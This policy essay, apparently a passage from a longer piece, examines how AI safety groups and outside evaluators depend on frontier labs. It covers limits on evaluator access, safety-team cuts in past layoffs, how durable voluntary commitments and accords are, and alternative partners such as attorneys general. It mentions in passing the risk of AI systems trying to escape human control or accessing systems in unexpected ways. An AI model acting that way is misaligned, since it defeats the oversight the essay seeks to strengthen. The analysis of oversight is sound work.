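Despite these ties, METR published an unwelcome finding that Anthropic's July models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that even a fully independent auditor would have to rely largely on judgement, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Other researchers cannot test that judgement unless they can see the evidence.

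The terms on which evaluators work have varied a good deal. In September, METR (2026) published a summary of its tests of Claude Mythos 5.1 that Anthropic had been allowed to edit. Anthropic could have blocked an October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce.

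| Arrangement in 2026 | What evaluators could see | The lab's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's tests of Claude Mythos 5.1 | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, one interview, ten working days with the model | Could edit the summary, though METR approved the final text |
| METR's review of an Anthropic report on misalignment | The internal report only | Could veto or redact, but did neither |
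| METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic | Internal data and about fifteen interviews | Could redact non-public information |
| Apollo's four months at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | Can request redactions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |

Altman promised OpenAI's evaluators the same access as employees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilots but says they do not meet that promise. For example, Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Many safety researchers also told NPR that the programme fell far short (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

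Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work publicly an essential part of the deal. Apollo soon used that right. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's statement that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, perhaps too much to allow a firm conclusion. OpenAI could still raise money at the time.

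### Remmelt's case against working from the inside

Remmelt thinks the inside strategy was failing even during the boom, and he expects a crash to end it. In his view, OpenAI and Anthropic have betrayed the people who warned them about human extinction and used safety research for their own ends. He also thinks years of trying to influence the labs have left the safety community without the allies it would need to restrict them.

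Building a movement takes a long time because organisers have to listen to many communities, agree on a campaign and train people to run it. If a crash comes first, Remmelt says, the only option is to mobilise groups that already exist, and safety advocates are badly placed to do that. He therefore wants donors to support groups already resisting AI and, at the first signs of a crash, to give seed money to many of them quickly.

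Remmelt's argument is strongest on enforcement. METR cannot use what it learned at Anthropic to stop a training run, and if the company failed, their agreement would probably end too. His argument is weaker on information. A movement with no contacts inside the labs would not have known about the 1.97 figure, and might demand rules for dangers the labs had already dealt with while missing new ones. Campaigners and evaluators therefore need each other, even if one organisation cannot easily do both jobs.

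### What earlier layoffs did to safety teams

The technology layoffs of 2022 and 2023 are the closest precedent for what a crash would do to lab safety teams. The Twitter safety figures below come from Australia's online safety regulator, which required the company to provide them. CNBC found Meta's job cuts in government filings, and the newsletter Platformer reported on Microsoft's team.

| Company | Whole workforce | Safety and ethics staff |
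|---|---|---|
| Twitter | From about 7,500 to 1,500 | Trust and safety, including contractors: from 4,062 to 2,849. Safety engineers: from 279 to 55 |
| Meta | 21,000 jobs cut, about a quarter | Responsible Innovation team of about two dozen disbanded; more than 100 other jobs in trust, integrity and responsibility cut |
| Microsoft | 10,000 jobs cut, under 5% | Ethics and society team: from about 30 in 2020 to 7 in late 2022, then closed in March 2023 |

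Elon Musk's takeover had left Twitter with about $13 billion of debt. The company cut its safety engineers by roughly 80%, about as deeply as the rest of its staff, but its wider trust and safety workforce fell by only 30%.

Microsoft is a more worrying precedent for the labs because it was not short of money. It closed the ethics and society team while investing billions in OpenAI. Platformer reported that an executive had told the team that senior managers wanted to get OpenAI's newest models to customers very quickly. Microsoft did keep other staff on this work, and that May it counted nearly 350 people working on responsible AI, about a third of them full time.

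The comparison has limits because Twitter and Meta employed most of these people to police what users posted, while much of a lab's safety research also makes its models more reliable and easier to sell. A lab in financial trouble might keep that research and cut work on dangers that customers never notice. Someone choosing between two jobs on a lab's safety team should therefore consider which one does more to help the lab sell its models.

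No downturn has yet tested the frontier labs this way. OpenAI disbanded its small mission alignment team in February 2026, but its revenue was growing, so a lack of money probably wasn't the reason. The autumn sell-off was short, and both OpenAI and Anthropic brought in more outside evaluators that season.

### Which commitments would survive

Twitter's sale also shows that a regulator's order can survive a change of owner that ends a voluntary commitment. Less than seven weeks after Musk took over, the company dissolved its Trust and Safety Council, a body of about 100 outside groups that advised it. But it was still bound by a Federal Trade Commission order that required a privacy programme with independent assessments. In 2023 the company, by then renamed X, asked a court to end the order, and the judge refused.

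Labs can change most of their commitments on their own, including the safety frameworks that set out which dangerous abilities they will test for and what they will do if they find them. In April 2025, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge not to train more capable models unless it already had adequate safeguards, partly because its competitors had made no such promise. Both changes came during a boom. California now requires large labs to publish and justify major changes to their frameworks but does not forbid the changes.

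The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is also voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed it with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as covering internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. It originally had no deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists those that the companies agreed in December:

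| Due by | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| End of 2026 | Set up an in-house safety monitoring team, bring in an outside auditor, and publish a schedule for introducing technical controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt its own minimum standards for the controls, and try to convene independent directors to check whether it is keeping to the Accord |

The auditors have no deadline for finishing. A lab could sign a contract in December and then give its auditor very little to examine. The companies also have a lot of freedom to decide what counts as fulfilling the Accord. OpenAI presents its new pilots as fulfilling it, although one of them, described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, lasts only six weeks. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the promised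 controls have the fairly specific purpose of stopping models from accessing systems "in unexpected ways".

Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the Accord, which matters because either might buy a failing lab. The Accord would be more durable as law, an option the White House was considering, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Until then, a lab that breaks its promise in a crash risks embarrassment and the president's displeasure.

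A lab's insolvency would weaken even some written contracts. American bankruptcy law lets a failed company abandon many agreements, leaving the other side to claim damages alongside other creditors. An evaluator that paid nothing for access to the lab would have almost no financial loss to claim, and a buyer of the lab's models would have no duty to restore that access.

Anthropic has two unusual protections. First, it is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Only shareholders can sue over this balance. Under Delaware law, those suing a listed company must together own at least 2% of its shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. A few donors could easily afford $2 million worth, which was about 22,500 shares at the closing price of 20 November. But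 they would probably lose, because the law protects directors who made an informed decision without a conflict of interest. If the board agrees, holders of a majority of voting shares can also end the company's public benefit status, unless its charter requires a larger majority.

The other protection is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic and can appoint some of its directors, eventually a majority. When the company described the trust in 2023, it said a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. Investors asked to rescue Anthropic in a crash could demand such a change in return. Anyone relying on the trust can check its current terms in the company's listing documents.

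OpenAI's promises to the attorneys general of Delaware and California may be harder to abandon. Before reorganising in 2025, OpenAI agreed that its directors would consider only its mission, not profit, when deciding safety and security issues. The attorneys general have the legal power and the staff to pursue a breach, whatever happens to OpenAI's share price.

### What other partners can do

Safety groups can find partners whose power does not come from the labs, but few of these partners are equally useful in a boom and a crash.

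| Partner | In a boom | In a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Legislators | Hold hearings and pass disclosure laws | Attach safety conditions to a rescue |
| State attorneys general | Sue over harm and false safety claims | Can continue most such cases during a bankruptcy |
| Courts | Make labs hand over documents | Oversee the sale of a failed lab's models |
| Regulators abroad | Restrict access to large markets | Keep that power, though fines based on turnover shrink |
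| Insurers and lenders | Have little hold over labs with plenty of cash | Set conditions for new loans or cover |
| Cloud providers | Check who is renting large amounts of computing power | May end up owning a lab |
| Universities | Train researchers and test public models | Hire former lab staff and buy cheap chips, if their own funding holds |
| Unions | Bargain over how employers use AI | Defend staff who object, but put saving jobs first |
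| Lab employees | Can refuse work and easily find another job | See safety cuts first, but have more to fear from dismissal |
| Opponents of data centres | Delay or block construction | Lose their target when builders cancel projects |

**Attorneys general** may be the most dependable of these partners. Eight sued OpenAI in October 2026, after Florida sued in June. According to Tech Policy Press, they accused the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI says it has built industry-leading protections for young users. Bankruptcy automatically pauses most private lawsuits against a company, but a state can usually continue a case that protects the public. It still has to wait with other creditors to collect any money. State officials could also use a lab's voluntary safety promises as evidence that it misled customers. Their current cases are mostly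 about chatbots, so safety groups would have to show them why models used only inside a lab matter too.

**Courts** can help or hurt AI safety work. In November, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued five AI companies to stop them from developing more advanced models, citing the companies' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity. Even if the non-profits lose, they may obtain documents that no evaluator has seen. But in September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, claiming that their leaders' public support for slowing down was an illegal agreement between competitors. A win for the subscribers would make it riskier for labs to coordinate on safety.

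**Regulators abroad** do not depend on American politics. The European Commission can now evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale, and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It could fine a lab with $50 billion in turnover up to $1.5 billion. If a crash halved that turnover, the maximum fine would also halve, but the Commission could still keep the lab's models off the European market. Reuters reported on 4 December that the Commission planned formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI.

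**Lenders** gain influence as labs run out of cash. A model's weights may be among the most valuable collateral a failing lab can offer, and they lose much of their value if someone steals them, so a lender has a financial reason to insist on good security. It has much less reason to care about dangers to other people, unless the lab would have to pay for the harm. Insurers care about claims for such harm, but they can protect themselves by refusing cover, and some American policies already exclude damage from generative AI.

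**Lab employees** know things that outsiders don't. Axios reported in November that many at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely, and that some wanted to stop training. Safety groups can offer these employees legal advice and a contact outside the company before they need either.

Employees do not always side with the people overseeing their company, however. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Many of them were expecting to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. A crash would weaken that financial motive for loyalty but also make it harder to find another job.

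### The costs of a wide coalition

Remmelt's possible allies include artists, privacy campaigners, families targeted by deepfakes, environmentalists and some Christian groups. He wants to fund many of them partly so that AI does not divide left and right as climate change did. The election results on data centres suggest that opposition can cross party lines, but a legislator may still judge a safety group by its most controversial partner.

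Partners may also want incompatible things. An environmental group might be satisfied if a data centre moved abroad, which would not make its models safer. Authors may settle for licence fees and then have an income that depends on the labs' success. A union may oppose a pause if its members build data centres.

The more partners that must approve a text, the less likely they are all to agree. If each has a 90% chance of accepting it, independently of the others, five partners would all accept 59% of the time and ten only 35%. A safety group can avoid this by forming separate coalitions for separate measures. It might work with unions on whistleblower protection and with privacy groups on access to company records, without endorsing their wider programmes.

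Money can damage these relationships too. Remmelt says leaders of other movements distrust safety groups because of their ties to technology donors. By his account, one fund cancelled a grant it had already promised, for political reasons it did not explain. He recommends supporting these movements without conditions. That would reassure their leaders, but a donor with no influence may end up paying for a campaign that makes false claims about AI. A written agreement could let a group choose its own message and let the donor stop funding it if it is dishonest or violent.

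### Testing dependence on one lab

A safety organisation can measure its dependence on a lab by listing every activity that would stop if that lab withdrew. The example below is for an invented group with ten staff.

| Activity | Staff | If Lab A withdraws |
|---|---|---|
| Testing Lab A's unreleased models | 3 | Stops |
| Testing public models with Lab A's free tokens | 2 | Stops unless the group can pay $200,000 a year |
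| Training researchers, most of whom join Lab A | 2 | Continues, but graduates struggle to find jobs |
| Recording AI incidents | 1 | Continues |
| Advising legislators | 2 | Continues, but with evidence that is going out of date |

Half of the staff would have to stop their current work. Setting aside $200,000 for tokens would reduce that number to three people for a year. The group could then ask Lab A for 90 days' notice before losing access, and for the right to keep and publish results the group already has. It could also plan other work for the three testers, such as investigating incidents for an attorney general.

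The group should repeat the exercise for each lab and then for several at once, since a crash could hit every lab that depends on outside investors in the same month. The list should also include donations from a lab's employees and shareholders, and less obvious help such as shared offices or introductions to officials.

Each group should be able to lose everything on the list and still pay its staff and publish its findings. The list doesn't have to be empty, since a group with nothing on it may know very little about the most powerful models. Each group should also ask its staff, preferably in private, whether they have ever softened a report to keep a lab's cooperation.
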